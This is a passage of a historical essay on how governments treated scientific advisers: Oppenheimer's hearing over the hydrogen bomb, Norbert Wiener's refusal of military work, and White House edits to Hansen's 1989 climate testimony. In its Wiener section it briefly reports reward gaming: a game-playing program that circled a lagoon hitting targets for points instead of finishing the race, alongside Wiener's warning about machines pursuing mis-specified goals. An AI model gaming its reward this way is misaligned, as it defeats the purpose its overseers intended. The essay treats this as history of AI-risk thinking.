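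The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defense secretary that a Soviet Super without an American one would be "intolerable", and that American restraint would not stop anyone else. They said these considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral objections, but did not explain why. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss quoted a June 1945 report in which some of the same advisers had recommended research on fusion weapons.

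*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, went along with it from 1947 and turned against it again after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Fermi changed sides as often. Galison and Bernstein attribute the common picture of two fixed camps to historians' reliance on the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing.

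Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Johnson sent him the Joint Chiefs' paper without going through the other two. According to an account from Oxford University Press, the three met Truman on January 31, 1950, and Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. Truman asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?"

The same day, Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the Super. In a letter to Lilienthal in the *Papers of Harry S Truman* (1950), he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to release no more official information about it without his approval. A secret order for an all-out effort followed in March, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

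The meeting lasted only seven minutes, but Truman had received the committee's report in November, along with the commissioners' views and the replies to both. The advisers lost to people who had read their argument and disagreed with it. Almost all of this was secret, so the public had no chance to judge the argument.

### The evidence changes

The design that the committee had doubted turned out to be poor. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that it needed far more tritium than Teller had expected, and that the fusion would probably die out instead of spreading through the deuterium. Bethe (1989) calls this older design Method A in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954 that stayed secret until 1980.

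In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found another way. They would put the fusion fuel in a separate package and use the energy of an atomic bomb to compress it before igniting it. Denser fuel burns faster, so the reaction can get going before the heat escapes. Oppenheimer supported the new design when the committee discussed it that June. He later testified that the 1951 program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an abridged edition of the hearing, Polenberg 2002).

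On November 1, 1952, the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb about 700 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Acting Defense Secretary Foster wrote that recent developments were so significant that the government should reconsider the scale of the whole program.

Oppenheimer's change of mind is awkward for both sides. The new design answered the technical objection but not the moral one, that the bomb would destroy cities, and the 1949 majority had wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. Either the moral objection had been less absolute than it sounded, or Oppenheimer thought that Truman's decision had settled it. But by the time the government moved against him, the disagreement over building the bomb was more than two years old and he no longer opposed it.

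The committee also thought a second weapons laboratory was unnecessary and would waste scarce scientists. Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence blamed Oppenheimer for the delay, according to another essay in The New York Review of Books. The commission gave them their laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Oppenheimer's term on the committee ended that year, and he kept only a consultant's contract and the clearance that went with it.

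### The clearance

The Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953 and changed the test for government employment. Truman's loyalty program had come to disqualify people if there was reasonable doubt about their loyalty. Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450, issued that April, required an official to find that employing the person was "clearly consistent with the interests of national security". A loyal person could fail this test because of careless habits or unwise friendships, and doubts now counted against the employee.

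The difference mattered for Oppenheimer, who had given money to communist causes until 1942 and whose brother, wife and former fiancée had all been communists. The commission had reviewed this history and cleared him in 1947, when Strauss was one of the commissioners. General Leslie Groves, who had hired Oppenheimer for Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that under the rules then in force "I would not clear Dr. Oppenheimer today".

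Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the commission in July 1953. Strauss and Oppenheimer had disliked each other for years. Strauss had once opposed exporting radioactive isotopes on military grounds, and Oppenheimer had told a congressional hearing that isotopes were less important than electronic devices but more important than vitamins. *In the matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Phippen, 2023), published by the Los Alamos laboratory, dates their rivalry from Strauss's humiliation at that hearing.

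In November 1953 William Borden, the former chief of staff of McMahon's committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. His letter contained little new information. It worried the White House mostly because Senator Joseph McCarthy, who had already asked the FBI about investigating Oppenheimer, might get hold of it. On December 3 Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. Polenberg thinks the administration feared an attack by McCarthy, a member of its own party, more than it feared Oppenheimer.

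Strauss and the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, gave Oppenheimer the charges on December 21. He had a day to choose between quietly ending the contract and asking for a hearing. He chose the hearing, which ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954, before a three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray, a university president who had been Truman's army secretary.

Gray described the hearing as "an inquiry and not a trial", but the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, cross-examined witnesses like a prosecutor and refused to name his witnesses in advance. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance, so he could not read secret documents and had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone. Strauss told an agent that the taps had been "most helpful" because they showed what the defense was planning, according to the notes for chapter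 seventeen of historian Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

Teller, one of the witnesses against Oppenheimer, did not accuse him of disloyalty but said that he would like to see the country's vital interests in "hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". The minister in the flood example judges an engineer in a similar way, by guessing at the engineer's goals instead of checking the advice.

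### Two sets of grounds

The board voted two to one on May 27 against restoring the clearance. The commission also voted against it, four to one and for different reasons, on June 29, the day before Oppenheimer's contract would have run out.

| Opinion | On the hydrogen bomb | On character and security | Restore clearance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray and Morgan, board majority | "Disturbing" conduct; more enthusiasm would have sped up the program | Loyal and discreet, but careless of security rules, easily influenced and not fully candid | No |
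| Evans, board dissent | Did not hinder the bomb | The government knew nearly all of this when it cleared him in 1947 | Yes |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, commission majority | Entitled to his opinion, which carried no weight | Lied to security officers and kept up communist friendships | No |
| Murray, separate opinion | Mistaken, but neither mistakes nor moral dissent are grounds for removal | Disobeyed security rules, and so was disloyal | No |
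| Smyth, commission dissent | The evidence does not support the charges | One inexcusable lie 11 years earlier; no leaked secrets | Yes |

Gray and his colleague Thomas Morgan found that Oppenheimer's opposition had delayed the bomb and concluded, in a passage quoted in Time's *The Atom*, that "whatever the motivation, the security interests of the U.S. were affected". By this standard, an adviser who gives honest, persuasive but unwelcome advice can become a security risk. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told the board that Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions". The third member, the chemist Ward Evans, called the decision a "black mark on the escutcheon of our country".

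When it announced its vote, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) dropped this ground and based its majority opinion on "character" and "associations". The majority even denied that the Gray Board had attached any importance to Oppenheimer's views in the 1949 debate. Gray and Morgan's own words contradict this, as does the original charge sheet. Its most important allegations concerned the hydrogen bomb, according to Smyth (1954) in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

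One of the majority's six examples of bad character brought the case back to the hydrogen bomb. Glenn Seaborg, the committee member who missed the 1949 meeting, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should hold back from the Super. Oppenheimer left this out of the committee's report and later testified that he had not known what Seaborg thought. Smyth found it hard to see how Oppenheimer could have forgotten the letter, but harder to see why he would have handed it over in his files if he were hiding it. Seaborg had also raised no objection when the committee reviewed its decision in December 1949.

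Commissioner Thomas Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, warned against creating a "crime of opinion" and defended Oppenheimer's right to moral objections. Yet he was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal, because he defined loyalty as obeying the security rules.

### The Chevalier affair

The case against Oppenheimer's conduct was stronger than his admirers sometimes admit. In late 1942 or early 1943 Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature, told him that George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused, but waited about eight months to report the approach. He then told an army security officer, Boris Pash, that there had been three approaches when there had been only one, and he refused to say who had made them. He named Chevalier in December 1943, when Groves ordered him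 to. In 1946 he admitted to the FBI that he had made up the account he gave Pash, and in 1954 he told the board that it had been "a cock-and-bull story".

The commission's majority concluded, harshly but logically, that Oppenheimer had either lied to a federal officer in 1943 or committed perjury in 1954. They added that he had helped to delay an espionage investigation and had seen Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953. An official who wanted to hold famous physicists to the same rules as junior clerks could have voted against him without considering the hydrogen bomb.

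Smyth agreed that the lie was inexcusable, but replied that nothing similar had happened since and that the purpose of a clearance is to keep secrets. The government had followed Oppenheimer, opened his mail and listened to his calls for much of 11 years without finding that he had ever given away a secret. Smyth also doubted that the facts were new. The majority said that the hearing had revealed significant information, but the main incidents had been in government files when the commission cleared Oppenheimer in 1947.

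The votes did not follow party lines either. Truman had appointed Smyth, Murray and Eugene Zuckert, and the last two voted against Oppenheimer. Strauss later hired Zuckert as a personal adviser, and *Notes for Chapter Eighteen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb records that this has made at least one historian suspicious of Zuckert's vote. The contract came after Zuckert had left the commission and does not prove a bargain. The new administration had supplied the tighter standard, the hostile chairman and the fear of McCarthy, but it needed the votes of Truman's appointees.

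### What a clearance controls

Rabi told the board that the proceeding was unnecessary. Oppenheimer was a consultant, he said, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". The commission could have let his contract expire without consulting him.

But that would not have stopped anyone else from asking. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, most information about nuclear weapons was "restricted data", which nobody could share with a person who lacked a clearance. As long as Oppenheimer had one, a military planner or a weapons designer could call him for an opinion. According to a letter excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the question was whether scientists could keep consulting him about highly classified material. Revoking the clearance stopped every office from consulting him on such material, including those that still wanted his advice.

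Revoking a clearance is an unusually powerful way to remove an expert for other reasons too. A government can suspend access first and hold the hearing afterwards. Oppenheimer lost access in December 1953 and waited six months for a decision. The reasons can also be entirely about the person, so nobody has to discuss the advice. And the expert must still keep old secrets, so if an official misdescribes a secret program in public, the expert may be unable to explain the error.

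Losing access also makes an expert's knowledge go out of date. Oppenheimer still lectured about nuclear weapons, but after 1953 he could not know how many bombs the United States had, what they could do or what the military planned to do with them. In 1949 his committee had questioned the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the commission's intelligence staff before writing its report. No physicist without that access could have produced the report.

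### Was the advice right?

Critics answered the 1949 advice on its merits while Oppenheimer still had his post, and the 1951 design provided new evidence. In those two respects, he lost an argument in the ordinary way. Whether the committee's claims held up depends on the claim.

Some of the predictions were poor. The majority had thought it uncertain that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but the Soviets tested a partly fusion-powered weapon in August 1953 and a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1955. McMahon erred in the other direction, fearing that Stalin might have one by 1952. The worry that making tritium for the Super would use up reactors needed for plutonium also proved largely unfounded. In 1954 Time reported that the hydrogen bomb had put no strain on the atomic bomb program, though it added that no physicist could have foreseen this. Murray wrote that Oppenheimer's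 technical and political reasons had both "been proved wrong".

The committee had given the Super a better than even chance of being built within five years, and the United States successfully tested a hydrogen bomb after three. The particular design the committee examined never worked. The committee's central claim was that the United States could safely decline to go first, and a successful test does not refute that.

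York defended this claim in 1975, after the government declassified the report. As the first director of the Livermore laboratory, he was not an opponent of the weapon. Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* summarized his conclusion that the committee's opposition "appears now to have been basically correct".

York reached this conclusion by imagining that Truman had taken the advice and the Soviets had continued their own work. The United States would have built better atomic bombs, as the committee wanted, and in 1952 it did test one of about 500 kilotons. The Soviet test of August 1953 would have alerted Washington, which could then have started its own program. In York's most probable case, the Soviets would have taken several years longer, until 1957 or 1958, because they would have had no American test to spur them on or learn from, and the Americans would still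 have been first. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would have tested in 1955, as they actually did, and the United States would have had a large stock of powerful atomic bombs to deter them until it caught up.

Historians with access to Soviet sources have been more skeptical that American restraint would have led to Soviet restraint. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard history of the Soviet program, thought it unlikely. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, before Truman decided whether to pursue one. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs before he became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness.

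This evidence seriously weakens the 1949 majority's hope of limiting war by example. It does less damage to York's argument, which assumed that the Soviets might go ahead anyway. His argument is more vulnerable on the length of the delay. Soviet weapons scientists later said they had learned little from the fallout of the 1952 American test. If so, they might not have been much slower without it. The worst case would then become the likely one, and the question would be whether a few hundred large atomic bombs could deter Stalin's successors for a year or two. York thought they could, but the Joint Chiefs of 1949 would not have taken that risk.

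Later events cannot settle whether it was wrong to build a weapon fit mainly for destroying cities. Murray said that the advisers had no special authority on this question, which is true, but that they were right to raise it anyway.

### The order of 2022

On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department inherited the commission's weapons work, vacated the 1954 decision. Phippen reports that the director of Los Alamos and eight of his predecessors had asked for this in April. Granholm said the commission had used a flawed process that broke its own regulations. She added that more evidence of bias and unfairness had since come to light, while the evidence of Oppenheimer's loyalty had grown stronger.

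The procedural complaint is well supported. The evidence includes the wiretaps, the secret documents that Garrison could not read, and Strauss's vote on a case he had helped to bring. The commission also refused to hear Oppenheimer's lawyers in person and accepted only a written brief. According to an opinion published by the Atomic Energy Commission, one commissioner thought even accepting the brief was too generous.

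An unfair hearing can still reach a defensible result, and the order does not make the Chevalier story true. The American Spectator's *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer* argues that the commission "rightfully revoked" the clearance, and also mocks Granholm's administration over fuel prices. The order could not restore Oppenheimer's influence, because he had died in 1967 and the decisions he might have advised on were long past.

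### Other scientists after 1954

In a 1954 petition to Eisenhower and the commission, 494 Los Alamos staff members said that the poorly founded decision would make it "increasingly difficult to obtain adequate scientific talent" for defense laboratories. The petition did not change the decision. Strict security rules had put scientists off even before the hearing. *Time* mentioned a "whole parade" of top scientists who had left the commission before Smyth agreed to serve another term.

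Leading scientists continued to work with the government, though. Rabi, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman, stayed until 1956. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had testified for Oppenheimer, became a commissioner in 1955. Rabi and Hans Bethe, another of his witnesses, both joined the White House science committee that Eisenhower set up in 1957. Smyth, however, resigned within months of his dissent. Few scientists of that rank refused all military work, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener had done in 1947.

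These were famous people with secure positions, so we can't infer much from their cases about how a younger scientist would decide whether to take a government job, or whether to speak frankly in one. The hearing gave younger scientists reasons for caution. Gray told witnesses before they testified that the proceedings were strictly confidential, but in June 1954 the commission published 992 pages of transcript. Two members of Congress's atomic energy committee objected that if the record was fit to publish, the hearing should have been public, according to a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists. An adviser who read the transcript would have learned that a committee report written for five officials could be used five years later as evidence about its author's character.

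Some of Oppenheimer's enemies went further than the commission had. According to a 1982 critique in Los Alamos Science, the sources for a popular 1954 book about the hydrogen bomb considered anyone who had expressed misgivings about the bomb to be subversive. On the other side, many of Teller's old colleagues at Los Alamos shunned him for testifying against Oppenheimer, although he kept his clearance and went on advising governments for decades.

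## Withdrawal by the expert: Norbert Wiener

An expert can also give up access voluntarily. Oppenheimer kept advising the government after the Second World War until it shut him out, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave up his influence over military technology by refusing to do any more military work. Neither a change of government nor a party label played a part. Wiener spent the rest of his life warning the public that automation would put people out of work and that machines might pursue goals their makers never intended.

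### From aiming guns to cybernetics

During the war Wiener, a professor at MIT, worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on a better way to aim anti-aircraft guns. A gunner has to aim where the plane will be when the shell arrives. If the shell takes 20 seconds and the plane flies at 130 meters per second, that point is 2.6 kilometers ahead of the plane, and the pilot may turn at any moment. Wiener treated the flight path as partly random and worked out how to predict the plane's position from its past track with the smallest average error.

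The physicist Freeman Dyson describes what happened next in his New York Review of Books review of *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, Conway and Siegelman's biography of Wiener. The army could not wait for the new system, so it chose a simpler one from Bell Laboratories, and Wiener and Bigelow's design never saw combat.

The work did give Wiener the central idea of a new field he called cybernetics. A gun-aiming system measures how far off target it is and uses the difference to correct itself, which engineers call feedback. A person reaching for a glass does much the same. Wiener thought the same mathematics of control and communication could describe both animals and machines.

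### The refusal

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki appalled Wiener. That fall he wrote a letter to MIT's president saying he meant to leave science because scientists had become the military's armorers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Norbert* by Ronald Kline, a historian of engineering at Cornell. Kline adds that Wiener may never have sent the letter. Wiener stayed at MIT but stopped working for the military.

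An engineer on a guided missile project at Boeing asked Wiener for a paper he had written for the government during the war. The Atlantic Monthly published his reply, *A Scientist Rebels*, in January 1947. Wiener (1947) argued that the atomic bombings had shown that supplying scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use it, and that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He also turned down an invitation to a military-sponsored symposium on computers and later refused grants from the Defense Department.

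The weakest claim in Wiener's letter was that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and gave Americans no protection. Guided missiles can also shoot down bombers, and by the mid-1950s the US Army had placed such missiles around American cities. Wiener had spent the war working on ways to shoot down bombers, so this use should have occurred to him.

Boeing could still get the paper despite Wiener's refusal. He pointed out that the government owned it and could supply it, and admitted that he was protesting only "pro forma". He published the letter so that other scientists could make up their own minds.

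A year later Wiener himself argued against withdrawal. In *Cybernetics* (1948), which Kline quotes, he considered giving up the subject because of its dangers, but decided that suppressing it would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". When scrupulous people leave a field, those who remain are on average less scrupulous. His compromise was to publish, educate the public, and confine his own research to areas far from war, such as physiology.

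Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, calls this position "very difficult, if not contradictory". Wiener felt responsible for his inventions, but he knew he could not control them by keeping quiet, because others would soon reach the same results. He withheld his labor and advice, but anyone in a weapons laboratory could still get his ideas by buying *Cybernetics*.

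### Warnings to unions and the public

*Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (Technology and Society, 2017) quotes a 1949 letter in which Wiener told Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, that automation could bring "large scale industrial unemployment". The two men corresponded for several years and considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change, but Triclot reports that nothing came of it.

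Reuther responded to automation by bargaining for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace workers with machines, and later by pressing for federal job training and aid to distressed communities, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). But he had reason enough to do this without Wiener, because factory jobs were disappearing.

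*The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) took the warning to a general audience and became a bestseller. Wiener argued that automatic factories could free people from inhuman work, but would bring "ruin and despair" if owners used them simply to exploit people.

Wiener was wrong about the timing of automation. He expected automatic factories to replace most manual labor before 1970, according to a review by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980), who adds that Wiener had few concrete proposals for dealing with the unemployment. American factories did adopt computers quickly. They had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, as Hong (2004) notes in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, published in 1964, Wiener treated unemployment from automation as a fact rather than a forecast. But the American unemployment rate was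 falling, and by 1966 it was below 4%.

### The 1960 paper

Wiener's other warning, about the goals people give machines, has held up better. He made it as early as 1949, in an essay on the machine age that The New York Times had requested. In a draft quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he predicted that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". The editor wanted to combine two drafts, Wiener declined, and the essay did not run.

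Wiener developed the idea in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by attacking the common belief that a machine can produce nothing that people did not put into it. His main example was IBM's checkers program, which reviewed its past games and adjusted the weight it gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

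Wiener argued that the danger came from combining speed with literal obedience. A machine may act so fast that people understand what it has done only when it is too late to stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about where his limbs are, so he falls over. Learning makes this worse, because the designer loses track of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

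Wiener warned that a machine pursues exactly the goal it has been given. If a bottle factory's program maximizes output, it may bankrupt the owner with unsold bottles before he realizes he should have stopped production six months earlier. His more alarming example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons, which would have to be trained on war games rather than real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice the nation. Anyone who cannot interrupt a machine must therefore be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

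### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what someone put in. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

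This was a real counterargument, and it answered part of Wiener's case. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and had written that the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction of rule by machines was coming closer. But slaves have wishes of their own, and Wiener had given no reason to think that a checkers program does.

But the bottle factory has no will either. It ruins its owner by doing what its programmer specified, so Samuel's premise that machines only follow instructions does not contradict Wiener's main warning. To answer that warning, Samuel needed to show that programmers can foresee the results of their instructions or can always step in early enough. Samuel had written every rule in his own checkers program, yet he lost to it because he could not foresee its moves well enough.

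Wiener had once stated the point in a way Samuel might have accepted. In 1952 he wrote that the machine's dangers were not those of an independent will but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quoted this in his 1981 comments on that paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which he called level-headed on the whole. He also wrote that Wiener had badly underestimated computers in 1952, had then developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". Samuel had two decades of evidence to support him on jobs, but much less on machines with the wrong goals, because by 1981 nobody had built learning machines powerful enough to test that warning.

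The exchange settled little. Samuel's reassurance reached the public, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper article in which IBM's experts say that electronic brains are no threat. But no agency or legislature was deciding what to do about learning machines, so neither man had a decision to influence. Samuel's employer sold computers, which gave readers a reason to check his argument but not to reject it.

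Timing matters for the first of the three questions. Samuel's reply came 13 years after Wiener's refusal, so it cannot explain why Wiener was outside government. No evidence that appeared before he withdrew undercut him either. His claim about goals survived. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing video game, rewarding it for points scored by hitting targets. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and did not finish the race. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes how closely parts of the 1960 article match later discussions of AI risk.

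### Where the money went

After the war the armed forces became the main funders of American computing, and they also funded cybernetics. Technology and Society reports Kline's finding that cybernetics settled in two military-funded laboratories, at MIT and the University of Illinois. MIT chose Jerome Wiesner, not Wiener, to head its new cybernetics research. According to Hong, the Navy paid for the Perceptron, an early learning machine modeled on networks of neurons, and the Air Force sponsored conferences on related subjects.

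Triclot writes that Wiener left computer science, which was funded mostly by the military, to design intelligent artificial limbs for disabled people. Wiener also disliked how administrators in the new "Megabuck Science" divided up the research and kept the parts separate for secrecy.

"Artificial intelligence" got its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that he chose the name partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose focus on analog feedback (working with continuous quantities such as voltages) he thought misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him. In addition, he wanted to state the field's ambition openly after a collection of papers with a more modest title had disappointed him.

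The Dartmouth workshop ran on $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, so military money did not cause the split, but it did help determine which side grew. McCarthy credits the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who argued around 1960 that the military was building huge command systems without supporting the science behind them. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, gave him an office and a budget, and he and his successors funded AI. They hardly consulted other scientists, and McCarthy thinks AI would have grown much more slowly if it had needed approval from advisory committees of physicists and biologists.

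This arrangement left a critic like Wiener with no obvious way to influence policy. Even if he had persuaded most American scientists that learning machines were dangerous, ARPA's grants might not have changed.

### Other reasons cybernetics faded

Cybernetics faded even though the military funded its laboratories without Wiener, so his refusal of military money is not enough to explain the decline. Triclot comes close to that explanation when he argues that nobody can understand the split between cybernetics and AI without the politics, though he calls the politics only part of the story.

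The biographers Conway and Siegelman emphasize a personal quarrel. In 1951 Wiener abruptly broke with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who had moved to MIT to work with him on the brain, and with McCulloch's young colleagues. They say Wiener's wife, Margaret, had falsely told him that the young men had seduced the couple's daughter. Dyson finds the evidence convincing but not conclusive, because it comes from one informant, who told the story about ten years later. Whatever caused the quarrel, it ended Wiener's collaboration on biology. The quarrel explains less about computing, where McCarthy and his colleagues had their own reasons for keeping away from Wiener.

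Cybernetics also had intellectual problems. Kline writes that in the 1960s scientists in Western Europe and North America began to doubt its rigor and its claim to apply to everything. Triclot adds that its many research programs fragmented it. It also faced strong competition from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in 1948. Dyson describes Shannon's theory as digital, clear and easy to apply, and it became part of every electronic engineer's training. Wiener had recommended digital computers in 1940, but he wrote about cybernetics almost entirely in analog terms.

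McCarthy was harsher, and thought that Wiener's attempt to explain biology and society through feedback had produced "few results of lasting value", because the important problems needed more than feedback and filtering. McCarthy had founded the rival field, so he had a stake in this judgment, and it has held up only in part. The leading AI systems are now neural networks that learn by correcting their errors, which makes them closer to the Perceptron than to the hand-written programs he preferred.

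The career of John von Neumann, the mathematician who had testified for Oppenheimer, is a rough test of how much Wiener's refusal of military money mattered. Von Neumann took government funds and worked on a general theory of automata. McCarthy judged that neither this theory nor cybernetics had done as well as the British logician Alan Turing's idea of studying thought by programming computers to carry it out. The comparison is imperfect because von Neumann died in 1957, before he could finish his theory. Still, Wiener's refusal probably explains why he had so little say over American computing better than it explains why cybernetics failed as a discipline.

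### What refusal cost and what it preserved

Steve Heims's double biography casts Wiener as the moral scientist and von Neumann as the immoral one. McCarthy and Dyson both thought this unfair. Wiener and von Neumann respected each other, and Wiener did not try to stop his friends from doing work he refused to do himself. When von Neumann started building a computer in Princeton, Wiener recommended Bigelow, his own wartime partner, to run the hardware.

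Refusal probably helped Wiener with the public. The *Atlantic* letter quickly made him famous, and he gave something up by turning down grants, which was better evidence of his independence than any claim to be impartial. By the logic of the flood example, however, officials he had called "irresponsible militarists" had reason to conclude that his goals were far from theirs and that they could expect little useful advice from him on weapons.

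Wiener could say what he liked about computers, war and employers without risking a contract or a clearance. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, welcomed him, and he advised the Indian government on industrial policy. In the Soviet Union he told his hosts that science must be free of political ideology, but they ignored this and enthusiastically adopted cybernetics. The US government gave him the National Medal of Science in 1963, as Donaldson notes in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a set of course slides on Wiener's paper.

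One drawback of this freedom was that Wiener had less access to information. In the 1960 paper he wrote that simple automatic machines were "probably already in use" for push-button war. An adviser with a clearance could have found out whether they were, and could have asked what their instructions were. Wiener could describe the general danger but could not say what was wrong with a particular system, which is often what an official needs in order to act.

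He also had protection that most scientists lack. When he refused, he was already a full professor at MIT, highly respected by other mathematicians, and much of his work needed little equipment. A young computer engineer who refused military money in the 1950s would have been refusing most of the money in the field, and magazines probably would not have published a letter explaining the decision.

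## Controlling reports and data: climate scientists

Oppenheimer and Wiener both ended up outside the government, Oppenheimer by force and Wiener by choice. Officials can also leave scientists in their jobs but change what Congress and the public hear from them. American climate science has the longest record of this, because federal agencies employ many of the field's researchers and the White House can review much of what they say in public.

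### Hansen's testimony, 1989

James Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which runs computer models of the climate. In June 1988 he warned the Senate about global warming, which was not yet a partisan issue. That summer George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect".

Hansen was due to testify again on May 8, 1989, to a subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, a Democratic senator. NASA had to clear his written text with the White House budget office, on the ground that NASA's plans should agree with the president's budget. On the Friday before the hearing, the budget office demanded changes. Hansen (2024), in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, a draft chapter of a memoir, describes three that he could not accept:

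- Hansen had predicted worse droughts and heavier storms. A new passage told senators to treat such changes as estimates from evolving models and "not as reliable predictions".
- A new sentence said that nobody knew how much of the change in the factors driving the climate came from human activities and how much from natural processes.
- Hansen had written that many ways of cutting carbon dioxide would make economic sense even without a greenhouse effect. The new wording said that any such policy should make sense on other grounds, which is a rule for choosing policies.

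NASA told Hansen to accept the changes to his testimony or stay away from the hearing. He accepted them, then faxed Gore questions that would let Hansen disown the changes when he testified. The New York Times put the story on its front page the morning of the hearing. The budget office confirmed that it had altered the text, and all three television networks covered the story, according to All Our Yesterdays' *May 8, 1989* (2026).

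The first edit had some scientific support. In *Political Interference with Government Climate Change Science*, Hansen (2007) conceded that some other scientists had agreed with the budget office. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games*, published the week after the hearing, condemned the office for putting words in Hansen's mouth but said he had claimed too much certainty for computer projections, though his text already said that it might not represent a scientific consensus. The second edit was harder to defend, because scientists knew that people were causing most of the rise in greenhouse gases, and the third had nothing to do with science.

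Hansen blames John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, who opposed a climate treaty because he thought enemies of economic growth would use it to impose regulation. Sununu, who had a doctorate in engineering, also argued that the oceans could absorb so much heat that warming would be negligible. The climate modeler Warren Washington explained to him that only the upper ocean matters over short periods. So people in the White House were debating the science, but the senators would not have heard that debate and would have read the administration's doubts in the first person, as if they were Hansen's own.

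Later evidence supports Hansen on heat and rain more clearly than on storms. An essay critical of climate activism, published in the magazine Asterisk, accepts that heat waves and heavy rains have measurably intensified. It also says the latest UN assessment found no major global shifts in hurricanes, droughts or floods. However, that assessment did find it likely that a larger share of tropical cyclones now reach the strongest categories.

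The edits to Hansen's testimony backfired because he could turn to Senator Al Gore. But Gore became vice president in 1993 and the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, so he probably also helped make climate change a partisan issue.

### The chair of the climate panel, 2002

Climate scientists had a clear political label by the time George W. Bush became president in January 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body founded in 1988, assesses climate research for governments. Its chairman at the time, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson, had served in the Clinton administration.

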